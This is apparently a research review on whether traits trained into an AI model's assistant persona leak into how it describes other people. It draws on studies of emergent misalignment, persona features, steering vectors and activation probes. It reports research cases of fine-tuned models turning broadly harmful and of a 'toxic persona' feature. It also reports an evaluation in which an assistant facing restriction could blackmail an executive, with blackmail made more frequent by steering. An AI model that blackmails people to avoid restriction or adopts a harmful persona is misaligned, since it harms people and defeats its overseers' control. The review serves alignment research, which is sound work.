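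*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) measures something closer to conduct. It trained one group of models on reactions written from the viewpoint of someone who believes they are incapable, and another on reactions written from the opposite belief. The first group then answered "I don't know" three to six times as often as the second to factual questions that they were able to answer. The self-description, or the belief behind it, therefore changed how the models handled questions that weren't about themselves. But some of the difference could come from the second group, if training on confident reactions made those models less willing to admit ignorance.

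## Does the trained trait spread to other people and characters?

A model trained to gamble will call itself a risk-taker, but few published studies test whether training a trait into an assistant also changes how it describes a friend, a public figure, the user or another AI. Some appendices may contain such tests that have gone unnoticed, but there is no established estimate of how much spread to expect. Most of the evidence is indirect, and much of it comes from models playing other individuals rather than describing them.

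### Spread within one individual

Cocola (2025) came close to running the missing test. Cocola fine-tuned GPT-4o to prefer either risky or safe options across varied choices. For example, one choice was between a galaxy with exactly 100 stars to discover and a galaxy with either 200 or none. When asked to name its attitude in one word, the model trained to prefer risk most often answered "bold". It also tended to choose the edgier answers to questions about careers, weekends and media, including "alternative conspiracy media", although the training data never mentioned conspiracy theories.

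Cocola then trained a model towards risk for 16 steps and towards safety for another 16. Its risk-taking and its other preferences changed together, and both peaked at the end of the first phase. The link was weaker for models trained on bare lotteries with random odds and payoffs, whose self-descriptions were also less consistent. The training seems to have changed more than the assistant's attitude to gambles, but every question was about the assistant, so the answers can't show whether the change spread to other people or characters. In the three questions that Cocola prints, the edgiest option also comes last, so unless the order varied, a new preference for last options would produce the same answers.

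The reversal would make a good leakage test. An experimenter could also ask about Maria throughout training. If her score rose during the first 16 steps and fell during the next 16, general side effects of fine-tuning would be a poor explanation, because there is no reason to expect them to reverse when the target does.

*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a trait can spread across subjects, which is easy to mistake for leakage. Fine-tuning on a single subject gave models an evil, sycophantic or fabricating character. The same character then appeared in their advice on health, careers and car maintenance, though the evil one was weaker than the others. These results concern one speaker, so they don't show how the model would describe a second person.

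The closest figure to a measured leakage ratio is still the 0.6 to 0.8 from Hao and Ho's question about extra copies. That question was about what the model would approve for another system, not what the other system was like.

### Two types of character in one model

Another way to study leakage is to teach one model different habits for different characters and test whether it keeps the habits separate. *Story Imprinting* (2026) does something similar, but the characters' names change from story to story, so the model learns about two types of people rather than two individuals.

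The researchers fine-tuned Kimi-K2.6, an open model, on 8,000 short stories in which one human character deals with another. The main character is a polite helper in half of them and a dismissive one in the other half. When someone tells a polite helper not to do something, the helper abruptly starts talking about bees. Dismissive helpers talk about crows instead. Only half the stories of each type include such an instruction, and a second dataset swaps the bees and crows in case one habit is easier to learn. The researchers then had ordinary chats with the assistant about other topics and at some point told it not to do something.

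The assistant showed the polite helpers' habit in about 50% of these chats and the dismissive helpers' habit in about 10%. When the comparison was with polite people asking for help, it showed the helpers' habit in roughly 30% of chats and the askers' habit in roughly 20%. When a system prompt (the hidden instructions before a chat) made the model dismissive, the dismissive characters' habit became the more common one. So the model had learned both habits and mostly attached each to the right type of character.

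The 10% looks like leakage from dismissive characters to an assistant that isn't dismissive. Strictly, though, the 50% is no better justified, since none of the stories were about an AI. The model seems to have learned something like "polite, helpful individuals do this" and counted the assistant as one of them.

Copying word patterns can't easily explain all of these results. In another set of stories, the narration hinted through body language that a helper liked or disliked spreadsheets, but the helper never said so and gave good advice either way. A model trained on helpers who seemed to like spreadsheets chose a spreadsheet task over an emotional support task 66% of the time, compared with 16% for a model trained on the opposite hints and 43% for one trained on neutral stories. The gap extended to choices between logic puzzles and comforting films or books, which the stories hadn't covered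 (61% against 32%).

The trait also spread along similarities that users would be unlikely to guess from chatting with the assistant. In stories that differed only in the university named on a cup or sweatshirt, GPT-4.1 adopted the habit of helpers from elite universities 49.6% of the time and the habit of helpers from other universities 21.7% of the time.

These experiments test whether traits spread from human characters to the assistant, which is the opposite direction from trait leakage. They also measure the assistant's behavior rather than how it describes people. But they suggest that traits may spread more between similar characters. If so, a model whose assistant is trained to love gambling should attribute that trait to a polite consultant more than to a surly bartender, and an experimenter who asked only about the bartender would underestimate the leakage. Testing this would require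 questions about several kinds of people. A stricter test would train the model on a character named Maria who has one habit and a brother, also with a fixed name, who has another, then ask the model about each of them and about itself.

A trait that spreads may still depend on the conditions shown in training. In a different set of stories, helpers give subtly harmful advice after somebody insults them. When only 100 of the 6,000 training stories were of this kind, GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with a rude user and in none with a polite one, so testing only polite conversations would have missed the trait.

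### Guessing what other people would choose

A model might also project its preferences onto other people without any special training. Humans show a similar tendency, called the false consensus effect. People who choose an option tend to think it is more common than people who choose the opposite think it is. Ross and colleagues demonstrated this in 1977 with short stories that end in a decision, such as whether to contest a speeding ticket.

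Choi, Hong and Kim (2024), in *People will agree what I think*, repeated the experiment on four models that are now long outdated. Each model played 40 invented students, read four of the original stories and estimated how many people would make a given choice. The effect is $\mu_1-\mu_2$, where $\mu_1$ is the average estimate for option 1 from students who chose it, and $\mu_2$ is the average estimate for the *same* option from students who chose option 2. It is zero when a student's own choice makes no difference to the estimate.

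| Effect in percentage points | Term paper | Supermarket | Traffic ticket | Space research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.3 | 8.3 | 2.5 | 20.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 20.0 | 25.5 | 0.0 | 9.1 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 11.3 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 17.8 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.9 | 40.5 | 9.3 | 3.3 |
| People (1977) | 21.5 | 18.3 | 20.1 | 17.2 |

Twelve of the sixteen model results were statistically significant. Averaged over the stories, the effect was about 8 to 14 points for the models and 19 for people. The human effect hardly varies between stories, but Mixtral's ranges from 0.9 to 40.5 points, so Mixtral doesn't seem to have one steady tendency.

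The design also makes it hard to call this effect projection. When the models could choose freely, most of their answers were one-sided. GPT-4, for example, preferred to write the term paper alone in all 40 roles, which left nobody in the comparison group. Choi and colleagues therefore told each student which option he or she had chosen. Because the prompt assigned this preference to a character, the effect could arise without the model attributing its own preference to anyone else. Choi and colleagues report that the effect also appeared in the free choices that did split.

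Other text in the prompt had just as much influence. In the supermarket story, adding an argument for the opposite choice reversed the effect in all four models, from 25.5 to -29.5 for Claude 3. Adding an irrelevant passage raised LLaMA 2's effect from 1.0 to 37.0.

### Why agreement need not be projection

Some false consensus isn't even a mistake. Suppose someone has no idea how many people would contest the ticket and treats every share from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After seeing $k$ of $n$ people contest it, the best estimate of the share is

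$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}.$$

Her own choice is a sample of one. If she contests the ticket, the estimate is 2/3, and if she pays, it is 1/3. The estimates of two such people who chose differently would differ by 33 points, far more than the 19 in the human data. Real people know something about each other, so their own choice should usually shift their estimate, but by less than this.

A model's estimate of other people can also influence its own choice. A model trained on a lot of text about how people behave might first estimate what most people would do and then choose the same. Its choice and its estimate would agree even though it hadn't attributed its own preferences to anyone. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) examines a tendency that could produce this, in which a model treats an option as good or correct simply because other people endorse it. Correlations between choices and estimates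 can't distinguish this copying from projection, but training a new preference into the model could.

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, found the reverse of the human effect in a newer version of the test. Each agent stated a preference and estimated how many others shared it, and the estimates were too low by 3.8 to 18.5 points in every condition. Bose attributes this to using repeated samples of the same model as the "others", since these agree with each other far more than people do. If 95 of 100 samples choose to contest the ticket and each estimates that 65% of people would, the score is -30 even if 65% is right for people. Bose recommends comparing the estimates with an outside population.

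Another of Bose's experiments suggests that any such test may be skewed if the model recognizes it. In the classic conformity experiment, people often go along with a group that gives an obviously wrong answer. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B went along 83.3% of the time when the prompt named the experiment, but never when the task looked routine. Choi and colleagues didn't name their experiment, but they used the 1977 stories, which may well have been in the models' training data along with the expected result, so new stories would be safer.

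### When only the reader's interests change

The best evidence of projection comes from a negotiation experiment with a known right answer. In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models from two families negotiate over job offers and supply contracts. Each deal had five issues, and each side had a private table that divided 100 points among the issues. A negotiator's top priority was the issue with the most points in its table.

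Li and colleagues gave the transcripts of 160 negotiations to a model that had not taken part in them. The model had to work out one negotiator's priorities from the transcript, and it also had a points table of its own. In one version, the model's table matched that negotiator's, and in the other it was the inverse. The transcript was the same in both versions, so a model that relied on it should have given the same answer each time.

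The reader named the right top priority 66.6% of the time with the matching table and 51.6% with the inverse one, a difference of 15.0 points (95% interval 10.9 to 19.1). Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Rewriting the negotiator's messages in a more assertive or accommodating tone made a difference of only 5.3 points, and describing the negotiator as senior or junior made no difference.

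This is strong evidence that something about the reader affects its picture of somebody else, but weaker evidence that this something is a self. The reader's table was a list of numbers in the prompt, and the task was to produce a similar list for the negotiator, so the model may have drifted towards whatever numbers the prompt contained. None of the experiment's nine versions gave the reader a third party's table. If an unrelated buyer's priorities shifted the answers by the same 15 points, the effect would have nothing to do with self and other.

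The spread was also quite narrow. In every negotiation, the two sides wanted the same outcome on one issue. A reader who assumed that others share its wishes should find that issue easily, but readers identified it only about 35% of the time, whichever table they had. So the tables influenced which issues seemed important to the negotiator but didn't lead readers to notice shared interests.

There is also evidence against a general tendency to project. The "curse of knowledge" is a human bias in which knowing a fact makes it harder to reason about someone who doesn't know it. *The Curse of Knowledge in Language Models* (Yongsatianchot, 2026) tested for this bias with a task in which somebody moves an object while its owner is away. GPT-5 gave nearly 100% probability to the owner acting on her outdated belief, whatever the model had learned about the object's new location. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini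 reasoned less well. This kind of puzzle is very common in training text, so GPT-5 may have learned the format. Even so, a model can evidently keep its own knowledge separate from a character's in one task and let a table of numbers influence its view of a negotiator in another. We can't predict from either result what happens to a trait trained into the weights.

### Playing characters on a shared model

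The characters a model plays can sound more distinct than they are. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) compares two characters that run on the same system, using two prompts. When asked about honest feedback on a friend's weak novel, the characters had clearly different voices but gave much the same advice. Across the two prompts, the sceptical character did add some precautions that fit its personality, such as keeping records before going to a manager about a co-worker. Two prompts are very few, but they illustrate why an experimenter should compare what characters recommend as well as how they sound.

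*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) is the largest study of how training affects the characters a model plays. Costa and Vicente ask what happens to a model's other characters when it learns to write insecure code and becomes broadly harmful. The assistant might become a darker character while the rest stay as they were. The model might also get worse at representing characters and telling them apart, which they call persona-model collapse. Both could happen together.

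The study used GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two large Qwen models, each in an original version, a version trained on insecure code and a control trained on secure code. Every version played 100 personas, such as a senior tour guide who specialises in Himalayan flora. In each role it rated 30 statements about morality from 0 to 5, including one that all children need to learn respect for authority. It rated each statement ten times per role, which gives 30,000 answers per version.

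The insecure versions gave more extreme answers in all four families. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 in 19% of its answers originally, 48% after secure code and 73% after insecure code. To compare whole distributions of ratings, Costa and Vicente used the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|Q)=\sum_{r=0}^{5}P(r)\log_2\frac{P(r)}{Q(r)},$$

where $P(r)$ is the share of answers with rating $r$ in the reference version and $Q(r)$ is the share in the other. It is zero for identical distributions. The average divergence was 2.03 bits from the original versions to the insecure ones and 0.57 bits to the secure ones. Between the original versions of the four models it was 0.19 bits.

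The answers also became less repeatable. Costa and Vicente measured repeatability as 1 divided by the average standard deviation of the ten answers to the same question in the same role. Repeatability fell by 75% on average after training on insecure code and by 60% after training on secure code. A 75% drop means the average standard deviation is 4 times the original, and a 60% drop means it is 2.5 times the original.

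So benign training caused much of the instability. The kind of instability differed, however. When repeated answers varied after secure code, about 70% of the variations covered a single point on the scale. After insecure code, 49 to 74% covered two points or more, depending on the model. The figures for GPT-4o show this most clearly:

| GPT-4o | Original | Secure code | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
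| Moral ratings at either end of the scale | 19% | 48% | 73% |
| Personality ratings at either end of the scale | 29.8% | 27.1% | 60.4% |
| Cases where repeated moral ratings differed by 4 or 5 points (of 3,000) | 0 | 2 | 109 |

The second row comes from a Big Five questionnaire with the same 100 personas. The secure training didn't make answers more extreme there, so its effect on the moral questionnaire isn't a general result of fine-tuning.

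### Why this isn't simple leakage

Costa and Vicente found that the 100 personas moved further apart after insecure training. For each question, they calculated the standard deviation of the personas' average ratings, then averaged it over all the questions. This figure rose by 70% on average, and by at least 37% in every family. If the assistant's new trait had spread to all the personas, they should have become more alike, or at least moved in the same direction. For example, if two personas' average ratings of a statement were 2 and 3, adding a point to both would leave them one point apart, and giving both the assistant's answer would leave no gap.

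The distance between personas can grow without the characters becoming richer. If the model can hardly express anything but strong agreement and strong disagreement, the same two personas may end up far apart, at 0 and 5, while any finer difference between them and the other 98 is lost. A larger distance could also hide some leakage, because personas can spread out and still drift in a common direction. Checking whether each persona's ratings moved towards those the same model gives without a persona could reveal such a drift.

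Oddly, when given no role, most of the insecure versions rated all five areas of morality highly, including care and fairness. When Costa and Vicente told the *original* models to play toxic characters, ratings for care and fairness fell. The insecure assistant therefore doesn't answer like a stereotypical villain, so it has no obvious villain's profile that could have spread to the tour guide.

The models hadn't simply lost their abilities, either. None of the four families showed a detectable drop on a broad test of knowledge, and all three versions of GPT-4o copied numbers from a table without a mistake in 300 tries. The Qwen results call for more caution because the older Qwen model's coherence score on open-ended questions fell from 98.8 to 45.6 out of 100 after training on secure code and to 51.2 after training on insecure code. Its unstable ratings may therefore be part of a wider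 breakdown. GPT-4o is the best evidence for collapse because its coherence stayed above 95 in every version, yet it had the largest gap in repeatability between the insecure and secure versions.

The effects were much smaller in two Qwen models trained with gentler settings on harmful medical, financial or sports advice. The distance between personas rose by 4 to 16%, and several of those increases were within the noise. Repeatability fell by 38 to 47%, compared with 26% after training on good medical advice.

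Costa and Vicente also recorded one Qwen model's activations as it took on 1,000 personas, and estimated how many independent directions accounted for the differences between personas. At the final layer, this number was 10.5% lower after insecure training than in the original model, a drop about 7 percentage points larger than the one after secure training. Averaged over all 94 layers, the insecure and secure versions differed by only half a point. This is modest support, based on a single training run of each kind.

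All of these answers came from a model told to answer as the persona, so they can't show how the model would describe a tour guide. The questionnaires also don't measure the harmfulness that training added. A model could undergo complete persona-model collapse and still describe Maria exactly as it did before.

### One character or a different picture of the world

Training might also affect a model's descriptions of people by changing what the model represents as true. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* compared persona training with emergent misalignment on this point and also tested a longer form of character training. The personas were 15 people from the past, including Darwin, who would have believed that light travels through an invisible aether. The researchers used a classifier on the model's activations to place such beliefs on a scale where 0 is typical of false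 statements and 1 of true ones. In a second test, they made it appear that the model had already asserted the belief. They then challenged the claim and recorded whether the model stood by it.

| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Shift towards "true" | Stood by the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% |
| Longer character training | 0.12 | 62% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% |

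The longer method started from a written description of the character's outlook and ended with self-descriptions in the character's voice. Models trained this way also denied modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than the original did. In what they would say and defend they came close to the misaligned model, but their internal picture of what is true had moved less than half as far. (The rows aren't fully comparable. The first two concern beliefs of the person's era. The shift in the last row concerns falsehoods that deny atrocities or praise the people behind them, while its 56% covers false statements on a wider range of subjects.)

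The short training had a selective effect, since the model stood by only 0.5% of similar falsehoods that the person would *not* have believed. Emergent misalignment didn't make the model generally credulous either. Falsehoods on neutral subjects stayed near zero, and when the researchers gave a character the same amount of training, the shift was still smaller. The researchers acknowledge that the classifier may track how plausible a statement sounds rather than belief.

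The researchers tested the trained characters with a system prompt that told the model who it was, so the results don't show whether the model trained as Darwin would still defend the aether as the plain assistant or when told to be Marie Curie. Removing or changing that prompt would show whether the belief is limited to the Darwin character.

The distinction also affects how to interpret a rise in Maria's score. If training on gambles has made the model represent "risky bets usually pay off" as true, it may predict that Maria would take the bet because it represents her as sensible, and a sensible person takes a good bet. Her score would rise as much as if the model had attributed its own taste for risk to her. To help separate these explanations, researchers could ask the model for the odds of winning, then ask about Maria with the odds stated in the question.

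## Whether self and others are represented alike inside the network

If Maria's score rises after the assistant learns to gamble, the network's activations have changed. The network might use a single representation of "takes risks" for whoever it is describing, so that strengthening it changes the description of everyone. Or it might store the assistant's traits separately from other people's, and then training could change one set without changing the other. Researchers can't easily distinguish these possibilities using the model's answers, so they have looked at its activations.

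### Reading activations and changing them

For every token, each layer of a network produces a list of numbers. In Qwen2.5-14B the list has 5,120 entries, so it is a point in a space with 5,120 dimensions. A direction in that space is a pattern of changes to the numbers. Researchers often find the direction for a trait as Weckauff and colleagues did for harmful behaviour, by subtracting one average from another:

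$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{no trait}}.$$

A vector $v$ that represents a trait of a character's personality is called a persona vector. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), one can be constructed automatically from just a plain-language description of the trait. The product $h\cdot v$ measures how strongly the trait is present at a token. The vector is called a steering vector when a multiple of it is added to the activations.

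A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of the text from the activations. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives the usual linear form, $Wh+b$, which produces one score for each possible answer. If a probe can tell from the activations at the end of a sentence that the character in it is brave, those activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change the activations and check whether the model's answer changes.

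### Where a described person's traits are stored

In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) wrote 10,000 prompts in which a user describes eight characters in four sentences each. Every description implies one of 15 traits, such as patient or athletic. They recorded Qwen3-32B's activations at the full stop of each sentence and trained a probe to identify the traits of all the characters described so far.

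An ordinary linear probe assumes that a trait looks the same wherever it appears. Bogdan and Lindsey allowed for several encodings by training several classifiers, which they call slots, together with a router that decides how much to rely on each:

$$\mathbf{p}_{e,t}=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_{e,t,k}\,W_k^{\top}\mathbf{h}_t\right).$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_t$ is the activation at token $t$, $W_k$ is the classifier for slot $k$, and $\alpha_{e,t,k}$ is the weight the router gives slot $k$ when the probe predicts the trait of character $e$. The researchers didn't specify what any slot was for.

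Averaged over all characters and positions, the probe was right 29.7% of the time with one slot, 47.0% with two and 56.3% with four, while guessing would give about 7%. One slot had specialised in the character currently being described, whose trait the probe identified almost perfectly. Another had specialised in the previous character. The weights of these two slots were almost uncorrelated (0.11), so "this character is brave" and "the previous character is brave" lie along different directions.

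The network uses the two slots differently. Bogdan and Lindsey tested this by patching, which means copying activations from one prompt into another. Copying activations at Alice's own tokens from a prompt where she is tall made the model more likely to say that somebody in the list was tall. Copying them at the tokens of the next character, Bob, had almost no effect, even though a probe can read Alice's height there too. Bob's tokens did matter when the question was who came after Alice.

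Another experiment compared self-descriptions with descriptions of others. The user and the assistant took turns describing characters, and at one point each described itself. The assistant's turn might begin "Me: I wake at dawn without alarms". The text came from the same pool as the other descriptions but was written in the first person. The probe recovered self-described traits from the same slots and at the same positions as third parties' traits, with about the same accuracy. No slot was reserved for the user or the assistant. Bogdan and Lindsey also found no special treatment of self-descriptions in Llama-3.3-70B or the much larger Qwen3-235B.

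This is the most direct evidence that a network represents its own traits and other people's alike, but it covers only traits stated in the prompt. The researchers supplied the assistant's words, so they didn't test traits the model had learned about the assistant in training. A probe for traits could also miss a separate signal that identifies the model itself, if the trait is represented the same way for the model and for others.

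### The emotions of whoever is speaking

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) started from stories about other people. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, each about a character who feels that emotion. They averaged the model's activations over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions. They also removed patterns of activity common in emotionally neutral text.

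The resulting directions affected what the assistant itself preferred and did. The researchers asked the model to choose between pairs of activities and converted its choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Steering with the "blissful" direction while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. In another test, an AI assistant could blackmail an executive who was about to restrict it. Steering an earlier snapshot of the model towards "desperate" made blackmail more common, while steering towards "calm" made it rarer. So the network uses some of the same representations for a desperate character in a story and for the assistant's own behaviour. Sofroniew and colleagues stress that this doesn't imply the model feels anything.

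They then checked whether the assistant has emotion directions too. They used dialogues between a human and an AI in which each speaker's emotion varied independently, and computed separate directions for each speaker's emotion during each speaker's turns. The direction for the assistant's emotion during its own turns was very similar to the one for the human's emotion during the human's turns. The two directions for the emotion of whoever was not speaking also resembled each other. But the directions for the current speaker's emotion were nearly perpendicular to those for the other speaker's. Renaming the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2" gave much the same result.

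The network therefore seems to distinguish the present speaker from the other party, and the assistant switches between these positions at every turn. The directions from third-person stories were closer to those for the present speaker than to those for the other party. The distinction between speakers closely resembles the one between the current and prior slots in Qwen, although the similarity may be superficial. In Claude, the relations between emotions were nearly the same in both sets of directions, whereas in Qwen the similarities between traits in one slot correlated at only 0.34 with those in the other.

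Readings along Claude's emotion directions also change quickly. In eight scenarios where a suitable reply would differ in emotion from the user's message, readings at the end of the message correlated at only 0.11 with readings just before the reply. The readings just before the reply predicted its emotion quite well (0.87). When Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a direction that carried a character's emotion at all times, they got a classifier that worked on similar dialogues but found little recognisable emotion in ordinary documents. If a text mentions a calm friend and later refers to "her", the friend's calmness reappears at that word in the later layers, so the model appears to retrieve an emotion when it is relevant.

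"The present speaker's emotion" does not fully describe what an emotion direction represents. In one prompt, a user reports feeling great after taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous dose. The user expresses no fear, but in later layers the "terrified" direction was more active on the user's own words than it was with a safe dose. A high reading while a model discusses Maria would therefore be weak evidence that the model attributes the trait to her.

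### A villain's feature in the assistant

Work on emergent misalignment has found something similar for character. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, each with its own direction and only a few active at a time. They trained it on part of GPT-4o's pre-training text and compared the model's features before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. From 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose activity rose most and steered the model with each one.

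The feature with the strongest effect on misalignment is the "toxic persona" feature. In pre-training text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Steering the original GPT-4o towards it produced harmful answers in the style of a comically evil character, and steering fine-tuned models away from it reduced their misalignment. The feature led to more recommendations of illegal acts but no more factual errors, so it seems to represent a kind of character rather than bad answers in general. It became more active even when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, although the models still scored 0% for misalignment at that level.

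In the researchers' explanation, which is much like the persona selection model, fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a villain that the model learned about in pre-training, possibly through this feature. The model therefore uses a single feature for both a fictional character's lines and the assistant's own answers. But the villain is the speaker in a quotation, so the feature may help the model speak *as* a villain. Strengthening it wouldn't necessarily make the assistant describe Maria as one.

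Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for the relevant directions in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful training. Nadaf gave the model the same response twice, once after a system prompt that called the speaker dangerously reckless and once after one that called the speaker carefully cautious. Because the response was identical, Nadaf attributes the difference in activations to the description of the speaker. Repeating this in four subject areas gave four subspaces (small sets of directions), which overlapped 657 times as much as random subspaces would. The table shows the effects of removing these directions from the activations or adding them.

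| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on harmful advice | 27.7% |
| Same training with the persona subspace removed | 0.0% |
| Same training with a random subspace removed | 27.5% |
| No fine-tuning, persona subspace added while answering | 45.4% |

The last row shows the strongest dose at which answers stayed reliably coherent. With the removal, the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in the training examples, so the fix was imprecise. In a separate experiment, Nadaf prevented harmful training from changing a related part of the weights. This reduced misalignment a little, but it also made the model worse at portraying a bad character on request. Its score for that ability was 3.50, compared with 9.31 after ordinary harmful training and 9.56 when an equivalent restriction was applied to random weights. Portraying a bad character and becoming misaligned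 may therefore depend partly on the same structure. These results come from one model that had already been through post-training, so they can't show that the structure came from pre-training.

### Villain stories are not enough

If the assistant and fictional villains share features, training on stories about villains might make the assistant misaligned. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They first found harmful features in four open models. Steering Gemma 3 27B with the strongest one made 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. They then searched a million web pages for those that activated such features most. These pages included descriptions of villains, accounts of domination, and a lot of sarcastic writing on many topics.

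The researchers cleaned up these pages, matched each with a suitable user prompt and fine-tuned three of the models on the results. At most 4.6% of a model's answers were misaligned, and in that run 32% were incoherent. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini write new questions and answers inspired by the same pages. After training on these pairs, up to 10.4% of Gemma 3's answers were misaligned and fewer than 10% were incoherent. When the pairs were inspired by random pages instead, 4.0% of answers were misaligned at the same settings, so the villainous content contributed to the misalignment.

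Vetter and colleagues suggest that harmful fine-tuning doesn't create a new persona but attaches an existing one to the assistant role. If so, a network can learn a lot about villains without the assistant becoming one. Their data fit this fairly well, since training on the unedited pages increased the targeted feature's activity in 21 of 23 cases without making the models coherently misaligned.

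Less interesting explanations could also account for this result. Models trained on the unedited pages often wrote text that looked like a web page, so they barely behaved like assistants that could be tested. The more effective pairs differed from the pages in both their question-and-answer structure and their machine phrasing, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. The effect was also modest. In the same study, standard harmful datasets produced misalignment rates of 17 to 35%, although those datasets were about five times larger.

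Harmful fine-tuning also weakened features connected with the assistant's identity. In a Llama model trained on bad medical advice, strengthening a feature for claims about the assistant's role cut misaligned answers from 22.9% to 1.7%. This suggests that the new character partly displaces the assistant, which would be odd if the assistant had no special place among the network's characters.

### How the assistant stands out

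The roles a model can play differ mainly in how far they are from the assistant. This dimension, called the assistant axis, is a good reason to think that the assistant persona has a special place inside the network. Lu and colleagues found that a model can also drift away from the assistant end of the axis in some ordinary conversations, without being steered or told to.

In the authorship experiment with Llama-3.1-70B, G. found that distance from the assistant also helps predict which summaries the model claims as its own. For each of the 22 personas, he measured how far the model's average activations under the instruction "You are a pirate", say, were from those of the plain assistant. He also measured an entropy gap. Entropy here is the model's uncertainty about the next token, and the gap for persona $p$ is

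$$\Delta H_p = H_{\text{Asst}}(\text{text}_p)-H_p(\text{text}_p),$$

which is how much more uncertain the model is about the persona's text when it reads as the assistant than when it reads as that persona. The rate at which the assistant claimed a text correlated at -0.88 with the persona's distance and at -0.81 with the entropy gap. Distance and gap correlated with each other at 0.66. So the assistant disowns text from personas that are far from it, which are also the ones whose text it finds hard to predict.

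The same rule fails between other personas. The distance between two of them predicted claims poorly, with an average correlation of -0.26. Distance couldn't explain the lopsided claims of the pirate and the dragon in any case, because it is the same in both directions. For the personas least like the assistant, the better predictor was the persona's advantage over the assistant in predicting the text, which G. writes as

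$$\Delta H_A(g;e)=H_{\text{Asst}}(\text{text}_g)-H_e(\text{text}_g),$$

where $g$ wrote the text and $e$ is judging it. How predictable the text was for its actual writer matters less.

Among the 23 reference points G. tried in this formula, the assistant ranked in the top three for seven of the eight most distinctive personas. It ranked only between 15th and 22nd for personas that resemble it, so its special status is clearest for personas unlike it. G. speculates that the model compares "I wrote this" with "the assistant wrote this" because the assistant is the only alternative always available to the model.

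G.'s steering results support a role for entropy but not this comparison. Pushing the activations along the main entropy direction could make the model claim almost every summary as its own, including those written by humans, or almost none. Most of this effect came from steering the tokens before the summary. When G. steered only the summary's tokens, the model became less likely to claim its own text, whichever way he pushed.

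Features linked to the assistant also often stay active when the model plays somebody else, but they are mostly inactive when it tells a story. *Many Are My Names* (2026) examines features that produce the assistant's characteristic traits when researchers strengthen them. On average, these features were active in 81.8% of samples when the model spoke as the assistant and 56.6% when it played a role. In stories, with one exception, they were active in no more than 2.2%. This is another reason to have the model describe other people rather than play them in third-person controls.

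### Shared traits and a marked speaker

These findings are compatible if a network represents traits in much the same way for everyone but separately keeps track of who is speaking. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) proposes a simple way to write this down. For each token of a message, the activation is roughly

$$h \approx c + \mathbf{1}[r=A]\,u + \varepsilon,$$

where $c$ is the content, $u$ is an offset that is present only when the message is the assistant's own ($r=A$), and $\varepsilon$ is everything else. When a later part of the network reads this activation along a direction $w$, the offset contributes $w\cdot u$. If that product is about zero, the reading is the same whoever wrote the message. If it isn't, the assistant's own messages stand out.

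The trait slots and the emotion directions behave as if the product were close to zero. To judge authorship, a network would need a direction for which the product is not close to zero. It could therefore use the same code for a brave assistant and a brave Maria while still recognising which messages are its own. This is only one way to reconcile the results, and G.'s measurements don't test it.

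The offset marks who wrote a message, not who it is about. When the assistant answers a question about Maria, the assistant is still the speaker. If training has made the assistant a gambler, that trait may be active while the model writes about Maria, and this could make "Maria would take the bet" more probable even though the model's representation of her hasn't changed.

An experimenter could check for this by measuring activation along the risk direction at Maria's name in the question, before the answer begins. If fine-tuning raised it more there than at unrelated words, the representation of Maria probably changed. If the increase appeared only once the assistant started to answer, the speaker's own trait would be a more likely cause. The comparison with unrelated words is needed because fine-tuning may add nearly the same vector everywhere, as the adapter for risky choices did.

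The expected amount of leakage depends on what the training changes. A vector added to every token would also be added to Maria's name, whereas training that attaches a gambling character to the assistant role might not affect how the model represents her. A shared representation makes leakage possible in both cases, but it doesn't guarantee an accurate self-description, since the directions for conduct and self-assessment are nearly perpendicular in harmful models.

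### Traits in a prompt and traits in the weights

The trait slots and the emotion directions come from traits present in text. When a prompt contains "Maria is brave", the model can attend to those tokens. A trait trained into the weights has no such tokens and has to appear through changes in how the network processes everything else, so the two kinds of trait may be stored quite differently.

*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) compares 24 versions of Qwen3-8B-Base, each fine-tuned towards a different trait, by how far their activations shifted on 50 neutral prompts. About 52% of the length of each shift lay along a single direction common to all of them, which seems to reflect fine-tuning in general. Two shifts with only this component in common would still have a cosine similarity of $0.52^2\approx0.27$.

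After the common direction was removed, traits that behave as opposites, such as caring for humans and acquiring resources, were no more opposed in the activations than random pairs. In contrast, the emotion directions from Claude's stories for joy and sadness point in opposing directions. This comparison is loose because the models and the traits also differ. Still, a direction taken from stories about gamblers may not capture how training on gambles has changed a model.

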